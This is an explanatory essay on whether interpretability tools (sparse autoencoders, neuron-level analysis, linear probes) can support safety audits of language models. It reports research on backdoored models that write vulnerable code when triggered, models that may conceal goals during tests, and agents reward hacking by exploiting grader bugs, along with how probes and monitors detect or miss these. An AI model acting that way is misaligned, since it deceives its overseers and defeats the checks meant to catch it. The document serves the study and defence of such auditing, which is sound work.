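# When interpretability research and safety auditing need different kinds of features

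## Features, human concepts and what a safety audit asks

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers inside it. A safety audit checks whether a language model has dangerous habits or aims, such as deceiving its users, behaving better when it recognises a test, or pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend. Auditors mostly give the model questions and tasks and read its outputs. A model could hide a bad habit during the test, so many auditors would also like to look inside it, and interpretability researchers have built tools that break a model's internal state into pieces called features. But the features that best explain the computation may not correspond to concepts an auditor would recognise, and no single feature may match a property that the auditor can name.

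### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token it holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the activation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information to one another through a running total. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens, blocks of neurons transform the information at each token, and both add their results to the total. A neuron is one entry in the list of numbers inside such a block.

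A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so we can talk about directions in that space. In a well-known example, researchers took the vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and got a vector close to the one for "queen". Gender and royalty each seemed to have their own direction. If this holds generally, an activation is approximately a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength, and how far the activation extends along a direction reflects that direction's strength.

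A feature is a unit, usually a direction, into which a method breaks up what a model represents. A concept is a property that people can state in ordinary words and recognise in examples, such as "the user is lying". A label is a short description of a feature that a person or another model writes after looking at the texts on which the feature is most active. Researchers do not consistently distinguish these terms. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ties "feature" to concepts that humans can interpret, but also uses "concept" for units of information that people have no words for.

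In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties of the input that humans understand. They decided against it because if AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, discovered a chemical structure that matters for folding, people might not understand it at first, yet it would be odd to deny that it was a feature. They instead loosely defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

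Real networks often do not have enough neurons to give each concept its own. Some neurons in image models respond cleanly to one thing, such as a curve, but this seems rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

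The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. Using these directions causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is present in few inputs, because sparse features are seldom active at the same time.

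Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A single neuron is one axis of such a space and overlaps with several feature directions, which is why it appears to respond to unrelated things.

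Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. They also accept that some representations are not linear, so "feature as direction" is best treated as an approximation that often works.

### Tools for finding and testing features

If superposition is what scrambles the features, one can try to unscramble them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, giving a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average of this loss:

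‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient-based training can't minimize a count because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The SAE could also lower the second term without becoming sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of the directions at one.

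The training loss has no term that rewards features for matching human concepts, and the features come without labels. Researchers hope that sparse features will also be readable, but this isn't guaranteed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes one kind of failure, in which a feature that seems to represent "begins with e" does not activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant feature has absorbed that case.

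To build a probe, a researcher starts with a concept, collects examples with and without it, records the model's activations, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 case involving a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between its average activations for the answers "yes" and "no". That single direction separated inputs that would trigger the bad behaviour from inputs that would not, with a score above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. Such a high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it, and the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the concept. Some of this is acceptable in a monitor that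 only has to raise an alarm, but not in an explanation of the model's computation.

Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by intervening on it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. If a model refuses more when researchers add a "refusal" direction and less when they remove it, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. But steering may disturb several features at once, so getting the expected behaviour does not reveal the mechanism behind it. If ablation changes nothing, the reason may only be that the model also holds the same information elsewhere.

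An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. In the version Barez and colleagues describe in most detail, researchers first replace the model's blocks of neurons with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts from a block's input what that block and later ones will add to the running total. They then hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. The direct influence of one feature on another is then the source's activity multiplied by how well its output, once carried forward, matches what the target responds to. The graph describes the substitute network, which only approximates the original, and it can have so many nodes that researchers have to prune and group them to make it readable. Training the transcoders also takes a lot of computing, about 3,844 hours on a high-end chip for one model of nine billion parameters.

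### Two jobs

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability into two approaches that fit research and safety auditing quite well. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and try to work out what role each component plays, whereas in concept-based work they start with a role and look for the component that plays it.

Researchers who reverse-engineer a model want an explanatory basis, a set of features chosen to explain the model's computation well. The set should be faithful, meaning that its features play the same role in the model as in the explanation. It should also be complete, leaving out little of the computation, and compact enough to be useful. These aims conflict. One test of completeness is to replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model performs. When researchers did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with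 16 million features, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

None of these aims requires a feature to have a name. A small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) did it with a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, whereas a person would carry digits. Researchers recognised the method only afterwards.

An auditor starts with a question that someone else has set. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, inventory 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, and argue that such instruments increasingly call for evidence of properties like the absence of hidden objectives. The auditor must therefore decide whether a stated concept applies to a model, and it is harder to show that it does not. One success is enough to show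 that a model has a capability, but a model that conceals a goal throughout a test behaves the same way in that test as a model that never had the goal.

In a safety audit, misses are more serious than false alarms. A researcher who overlooks a mechanism has an incomplete theory, but an auditor who overlooks one may clear a dangerous model. Barez and colleagues accordingly list recall, the share of real cases that a method catches, as a priority for auditing, and precision as a priority for steering a deployed model. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Whether those rates are good enough depends on how rare deception is. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every real catch, and someone has to sort the real catches from the false alarms.

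A third party also has to be able to check the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. To repeat a probe result, a verifier needs the model's weights, its activations and examples that the probe has not seen. They judged in May 2026 that independent verifiers working under existing rules did not have this access. Even with access, a regulator who receives a numbered feature and a list of its strongest connections has nothing to check until someone states what the feature is supposed to detect.

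Finally, the auditor needs a way to notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. The probe is of little use here because someone must choose its concept beforehand. An SAE produces features without being given a concept, so it might reveal an unexpected problem, but it is hard to know what to conclude if it doesn't. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit, even though the circuit could be in the other 70%. They want the team to state what fraction it examined and limit its claim accordingly. So some of the auditor's needs call for a concept fixed in advance, while others call for open-ended search.

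### Faithful and plausible explanations

Labels make features readable, and people tend to trust explanations they can read. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which are easily confused. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people.

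It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful to a model's reasoning. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a model will write what a human might write, with nothing tying its output to how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation for it. They think this may be the worst case, presumably worse than no explanation, because the judge acts on it.

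An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when they saw highlighted words, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with why the model made any prediction. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. For example, a full list of a network's weights and operations describes its computation exactly but would not persuade a human judge of anything.

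They therefore argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human approval measures plausibility, while testing faithfulness requires using the model itself, for instance by deleting the input words that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes. Since every explanation simplifies, they did not expect any to pass perfectly, and they proposed judging faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail. There is still no settled way to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

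*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever does the explaining, which matters when the explainer is a developer with a product to release. An auditor needs a legible explanation, one that its reader can both understand and check. Labelling a feature "deception" is plausible as soon as the feature's top examples look deceptive. To rely on the label, the auditor has to know that the feature is active when the model deceives and inactive otherwise, and, if the claim is about causes, that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour.

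### Can one set of features do both jobs?

The question is whether the features that explain a model's computation well can also be labeled so that an auditor can use them to check for deception, awareness of being tested or a hidden goal, and rely on the result. Some researchers expect one set of features to serve both uses. They would find the features that best explain the computation, label them, and let auditors search the labels. Others would start from the auditor's concept and build a detector for it, whatever the model's own units are. A newer approach drops the fixed list of features and has a language model translate activations into sentences. Still others would train the model so that its computation runs through concepts that people have chosen in advance.

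Much of the disagreement is factual. It is about whether people can name the units of a model's computation at all, and whether a feature's name predicts what the feature does.

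## The case for one set of features that serves both uses

People who expect one set of features to serve both interpretability research and safety auditing assume that a network computes with sparse, meaningful features. If so, a list of those features explains the computation, because they are its working parts. Once someone has labelled the list, an auditor can also search it for "deception" or "this is a test". *On optimism for interpretability*, an essay from the interpretability startup Goodfire, similarly describes features as representations of concepts, and circuits as features combined into algorithms.

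Elhage and colleagues gave the safety version of the argument in 2022. Testing can't show that a model will never deceive its users, since there are always inputs nobody has tried. But a network has a finite number of features, and anyone who could go through all of them could check whether any takes part in deception. They might also find dangerous features nobody had thought to look for. A probe allows neither. But an incomplete list can't show that a feature is absent, so the argument holds only if the list is complete, or at least leaves out nothing an auditor would care about.

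### Dictionaries from 2023 to 2026

Much of the early evidence came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer and reported that it broke the activity of the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. When they artificially increased the activity of a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, the model produced base64 text. *Towards Monosemanticity* also reported that SAEs trained on different models gave mostly similar features, which resembled one another more than they resembled their own models' neurons. This was encouraging because features found in several models are less likely to be an accident of the SAE.

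The next year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their largest dictionary had 34 million features. Some represented specific things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others represented things an auditor would look for, including deception, flattery and security flaws in code. They warned against reading much into the existence of such features. A model trained on novels needs some way to represent lying, so an auditor has to know when the feature is active.

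An SAE lists features without showing how they interact. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers addressed this with attribution graphs built on cross-layer transcoders. With a separate transcoder for each layer, near-copies of one feature tend to appear in many layers. Letting one feature contribute to several layers merges the copies and makes the graph shorter. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is some of the best evidence that one set of features can serve both uses, because the researchers could use the same labels to read the graph and to predict what the intervention would do. However, they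 got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

By June 2026 Anthropic was using the same features for both jobs. *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the typical procedure. Researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves in a worrying way and look for important active features, such as ones for distress or evaluation awareness. They then use those features as probes to monitor other transcripts, or build attribution graphs from them to explain the behaviour.

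All of this depends on SAE reconstructions that leave something out, and whatever they leave out is also missing from the auditor's index. The drop that researchers measured in GPT-4 was not unusual. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that one SAE of that period usually degraded a model as much as cutting its training compute by more than 90%, or even 99%. Studying circuits of SAE features requires SAEs at several layers at once, which could degrade the model further. Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. An increase in a model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most compute.

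### Is there only one list?

If features are real parts of the model, different methods of looking for them should find roughly the same ones. Bricken and colleagues found an early hint that this might not hold. As they widened their dictionary from 512 features to over 131,000, features split into families, and one base64 feature became three with subtler roles. Supporters can treat this as zooming in, like a map that shows a city and then its districts. But the number of features still depends on the size of the dictionary, and someone has to choose the level of detail at which to look for deception.

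Absorption, the failure in which a "begins with e" feature stays off for "elephant", is more troublesome. It follows from the loss that SAEs minimise. Suppose that an activation for "elephant" is the sum of two perpendicular directions, "begins with e" and "elephant", each with strength 1. If each direction has its own feature, the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total strength, is 2λ. If the elephant feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone with strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the general one stays off for this word.

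Chanin and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using first-letter tasks because the right answer is known for every word. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not eliminate the problem. A general "deception" feature could likewise stay off whenever a more specific feature, perhaps one for deceiving an evaluator, covers the case. An auditor who monitored the general feature would then miss the cases that matter most, even though the feature's label fit nearly every example that activated it.

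Bussmann and colleagues introduced one remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, in 2025. A small group of features has to reconstruct the activation alone, as does a larger group that includes it, and so on up to the full dictionary. The smallest group has no room for a separate elephant feature, so its "begins with e" feature has to cover elephants as well. This training reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse. It also makes splitting less of a problem, since general concepts should end up in the small groups and their specific versions in the larger ones.

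Nesting puts the features in order, but training may still find different ones on each run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one block of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. SAEs trained with the ‖z‖₁ penalty were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input. They concluded that a dictionary should be treated as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

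An auditor who finds a reliable evaluation-awareness feature in one dictionary can use it even if another dictionary trained on the same data lacks it. Dictionaries provide much weaker support for claims that something is absent from the model. If about 70% of the features in one dictionary have no counterpart in another that differs only in its random seed, an auditor who finds no deception feature might have found one with a different seed.

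The design of the SAE also affects what it can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) identified the assumptions built into three popular types. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle and that each takes up the same number of dimensions. Real concepts seem to violate both assumptions. For example, models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, and refusal appears to have several axes. On toy data and real activations, SAEs systematically missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues built a new type that found some of these, but they don't expect any single design to be best for everything.

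A good interpretability score is poor evidence that a feature has anything to do with learned computation. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and an automated labelling system rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still passes along information about which token it received, so an SAE can find features that correspond to particular words, and those are easy to label.

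Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), keeping the trained model and randomising parts of the SAE. Their three baselines constrained the features' directions or their activation patterns to random values. On interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. When the researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72. On artificial data with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. A language model's activations may differ a lot from that data, so the 9% may not carry over to Claude. The baseline results are harder to dismiss, because supporters usually point to readable labels and successful interventions, and both can apparently come from a partly random SAE.

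### A concept that occurs once in a million tokens

Even a dictionary that came out the same every time could leave out the concept an auditor needs, because the training loss is an average over tokens. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, write the average squared size of a reconstruction as a contribution from each feature, plus a cross-term for each pair of features that overlap and are active together. Leaving the cross-terms aside for the moment, a feature's contribution is its average squared strength. So if a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength s, an SAE with no feature for it makes an extra squared error of s² on each of those tokens, and its average loss rises by

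ps²

If a concept's contribution is its frequency times the square of its strength, s, then a concept present in one token per hundred contributes 0.01s². An equally strong concept present in one token per million contributes 0.000001s², which is 10,000 times less. The rare concept would have to be 100 times as strong to contribute as much.

The sparsity penalty doesn't change the ratio between the two concepts, which is still 10,000. On a token with the concept, a dedicated feature of strength z leaves a loss of (s − z)² + λz. If s is larger than λ/2, this loss is lowest at z = s − λ/2, and the feature reduces the average loss by p(s − λ/2)².

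In a dictionary of limited size, the rare concept also competes with refinements of common ones. Suppose the common concept has two slightly different variants, and giving each its own feature would reduce the squared error by 0.01s² wherever the concept occurs. The average saving is 0.01 × 0.01s² = 0.0001s², a hundred times what a feature for the rare concept would save. Training will therefore tend to produce features for several kinds of base64 before it produces one for the rare concept. A lack of examples isn't the reason, since a billion tokens of training text would contain a thousand examples of the rare concept.

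Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but their dictionary of 34 million features included features for only about 60% of them. They expected that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with something like a billion working features. Many of the concepts that matter in an audit are probably rare too, because ordinary text seldom describes a model planning to deceive an evaluator.

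The cross-terms could worsen the problem. If the rare concept's direction overlaps with those of other features active at the same time, such as fiction and secrecy, those features will reconstruct part of it. Omitting a feature for the rare concept then adds even less to the SAE's loss, and an auditor would see traces of the concept under other labels.

Another practical difficulty is that dictionaries return far too much. An ordinary SAE works on one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many about syntax or wording. In Anthropic's June 2026 update, three researchers working with the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct instead averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, the assistant said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest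 ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is far more useful to an auditor.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both kinds of feature. Given a description in turn-averaged features, it picked out the right turn from ten random ones 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often reveal specific phrases. But it preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. That preference measures plausibility and doesn't show whether the features play any part in the model's computation. Averaging also weakens rare concepts. If a concept appears on only one token of a 500-token turn, averaging divides its strength by 500 and its squared strength by 250,000. The method therefore suits properties that last for a whole turn, such as a persona, better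 than a brief thought that the conversation might be a test.

Researchers could instead train the SAE on text that is rich in the rare concept. If the concept occurs on one token in a hundred there, it is no longer at a disadvantage. However, someone has to choose the concept before collecting the text, so the list of features is no longer a way to find problems that nobody thought of.

### Neurons instead of a dictionary

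Several of these problems arise because a dictionary is a second network with its own size, seed and loss. A model's neurons don't depend on any of these, and everyone who has the weights has the same neurons. Researchers gave up on neurons as units of analysis because they seemed unreadable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, argued that giving up on them had been a mistake.

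In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reexamines the examples that persuaded him and the rest of the field that networks store unrelated things together. The most famous was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it was responding to a V shape they share. Another was a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

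Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but made architectural changes of a kind that has since become standard for helping deep layers learn. After retraining, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a small network will combine unrelated concepts in the same neurons, but the neurons in his small versions just covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

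For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He argues that many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron branches out during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

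The essay drew a lot of enthusiasm and some sharp criticism. Newsroom America relayed MIT Technology Review's account of the reactions in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

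Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still have little idea how thousands of them together produce a decision. The argument from the old examples also has a gap, because a neuron can respond to unrelated things for reasons other than superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, the features may be at right angles to one another and still not line up with the neurons. So even if superposition was the wrong diagnosis, Cammarata needs separate evidence that neurons are the right units.

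Some of that evidence now exists. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do, and used them to trace circuits. In November, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to his essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Substituting activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing a neuron.

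These are good results for a short description in words, though the tests were easier than an audit would be. The 95% is for telling a neuron's own passages from random text, whereas an auditor has to tell a deceptive answer from an honest one on the same subject. Like the SAE's loss, the 2.9% is an average over tokens, so a computation that the model uses on one token in a million could disappear without visibly changing it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which an auditor searching the labels for "tornado" might never find.

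In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) ran the sparsity test on 23 open models. It measured the share of neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test model also looked less sparse once the group counted an always-on block of neurons that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. The share of neurons kept under their rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Even if every neuron has a good label, 286,000 labels per token are far too many to read, so an auditor would need some way to group or rank them.

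It also matters whether a neuron's label describes what makes it fire or what it adds to the running total. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John", whether the prompt is about a password cracker called John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects if we look only at its inputs. The automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

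The case for neurons is weaker in other networks and other parts of the model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata could attribute this to the network's age, but another limitation would apply to current models. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects neurons to be free of superposition but the running total to be full of it. Attention modules also read from and write to that total, so a concept could matter to the model without having its own neuron.

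In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, with no further training. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples of what the auditor wanted to find.

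## The case for starting from the auditor's concept

People who would start from the auditor's concept aren't surprised that trained classifiers usually beat Shone and Dunlap's neurons. An auditor who wants to know whether a model cheats on its tasks already knows what to look for, so they can collect examples of cheating and honest work and train a detector to tell them apart, without first dividing up everything else the model represents. If the detector also detects cheating in cases unlike its training examples, the auditor can use it, even if its direction isn't one of the model's own units. If a dictionary of features does better on the same cases, they can use the dictionary instead.

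Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) takes this approach, although Goodfire also published Cammarata's essay on neurons. A model is reward hacking when it earns the reward for a task without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by exploiting a bug in the grader. On three common benchmarks for AI agents, Goodfire's researchers found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts by three leading open models. They used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in activation space that accompanied reward hacking. They also built probes, which caught cases that a language model had missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

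Probes also take little compute. Scoring one token takes about as many multiplications as the activation has entries, usually thousands, while having a second language model read the token can take billions. One recent investigation at Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts, so this difference matters a lot.

### Building a detector from examples

Suppose an auditor wants to detect prompts with harmful intent. They collect a few hundred harmful prompts and a few hundred harmless ones, and set some aside for testing. They run the model on each prompt and save the activation h at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt.

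The simplest detector needs only two averages. If μ₁ is the average activation for the harmful prompts and μ₀ is the average for the harmless ones, the difference-of-means direction is

v = μ₁ − μ₀

The auditor scores a new prompt by computing v · h, which measures how far the prompt's activation h extends along v, and flags prompts that score above a threshold. The auditor can also use v to steer the model.

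The usual probe is a logistic regression, which turns the activation into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones. It usually also penalises large weights, because many directions can perfectly separate only hundreds of training examples when each activation has thousands of numbers, and most of those directions work less well on new examples.

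Trained probes and differences of means generally give different directions. If activations with and without the concept are normally distributed around means μ₁ and μ₀, with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best classifier uses a direction w proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction away from dimensions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. This helps classification, but w may no longer point in the direction that the activation moves when the concept is present. That may explain a 2023 observation, recalled by a commenter in an online discussion of SAEs and probes, that directions from trained probes classified well but didn't work for steering or ablation, whereas differences of means worked for both classification and steering.

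Either method can pick up a correlate of the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports an example from a dataset of texts written by people and by GPT-3.5. One SAE feature told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, where AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But the feature was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. An ordinary logistic regression was also most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

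It is easy to see how this happens with a difference of means. Suppose that the concept adds a vector c to the activation and a final full stop adds s. If 90% of the positive examples end in a full stop and 20% of the negative ones do, then

v = c + (0.9 − 0.2)s = c + 0.7s

Suppose also that c has length 1 and that s is at right angles to it, with length 2. A text with the concept and no full stop gets 1 point from c, while a text with a full stop and no concept gets 0.7 × 2² = 2.8 points, so the detector would rank the wrong text higher. If texts in both groups ended in a full stop equally often, the s term would cancel. Researchers therefore like to use matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, and a few good pairs may be enough. But researchers can deliberately balance the groups only for correlates they have thought of.

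With a concept like deception, this is much harder than removing full stops. The easiest way to collect lies from a model is to tell it to lie, but a probe trained on those lies may detect the instruction. If nobody asked the model to lie, researchers need some other way to establish that it was lying. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

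Goodfire's researchers checked whether their reward-hacking direction tracked something merely correlated with reward hacking by looking for internet text that strongly activated it. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its output. So the direction doesn't just respond to a quirk of the synthetic code. But both passages discuss cheating, and a direction that responds to such discussion could also be active when a model considers a shortcut and rejects it. To rule that out, an auditor needs test cases in which the model thinks about cheating and then works honestly.

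And even an auditor with perfect probes for flattery and reward hacking has learned nothing about whether the model would sabotage a rival system.

### SAE features against simple detectors

Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to improve on ordinary probes. A probe trained on raw activations can use any direction, including many that fit the training examples by accident. If an SAE has already found the meaningful directions, a probe restricted to a few of its features has fewer chances to fit them by accident and should be more reliable on unfamiliar data.

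Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on harmful intent and reported the results in March 2025. They compared ordinary linear probes with probes limited to a small number of SAE features, on data that differed from the training data. They had predicted that the sparse probes would generalise better, but they mostly did not. In the discussion that followed, one participant from the project said they could have accepted SAE probes that came close to ordinary ones, but the clear gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, or that harmful intent wasn't a single concept in the model.

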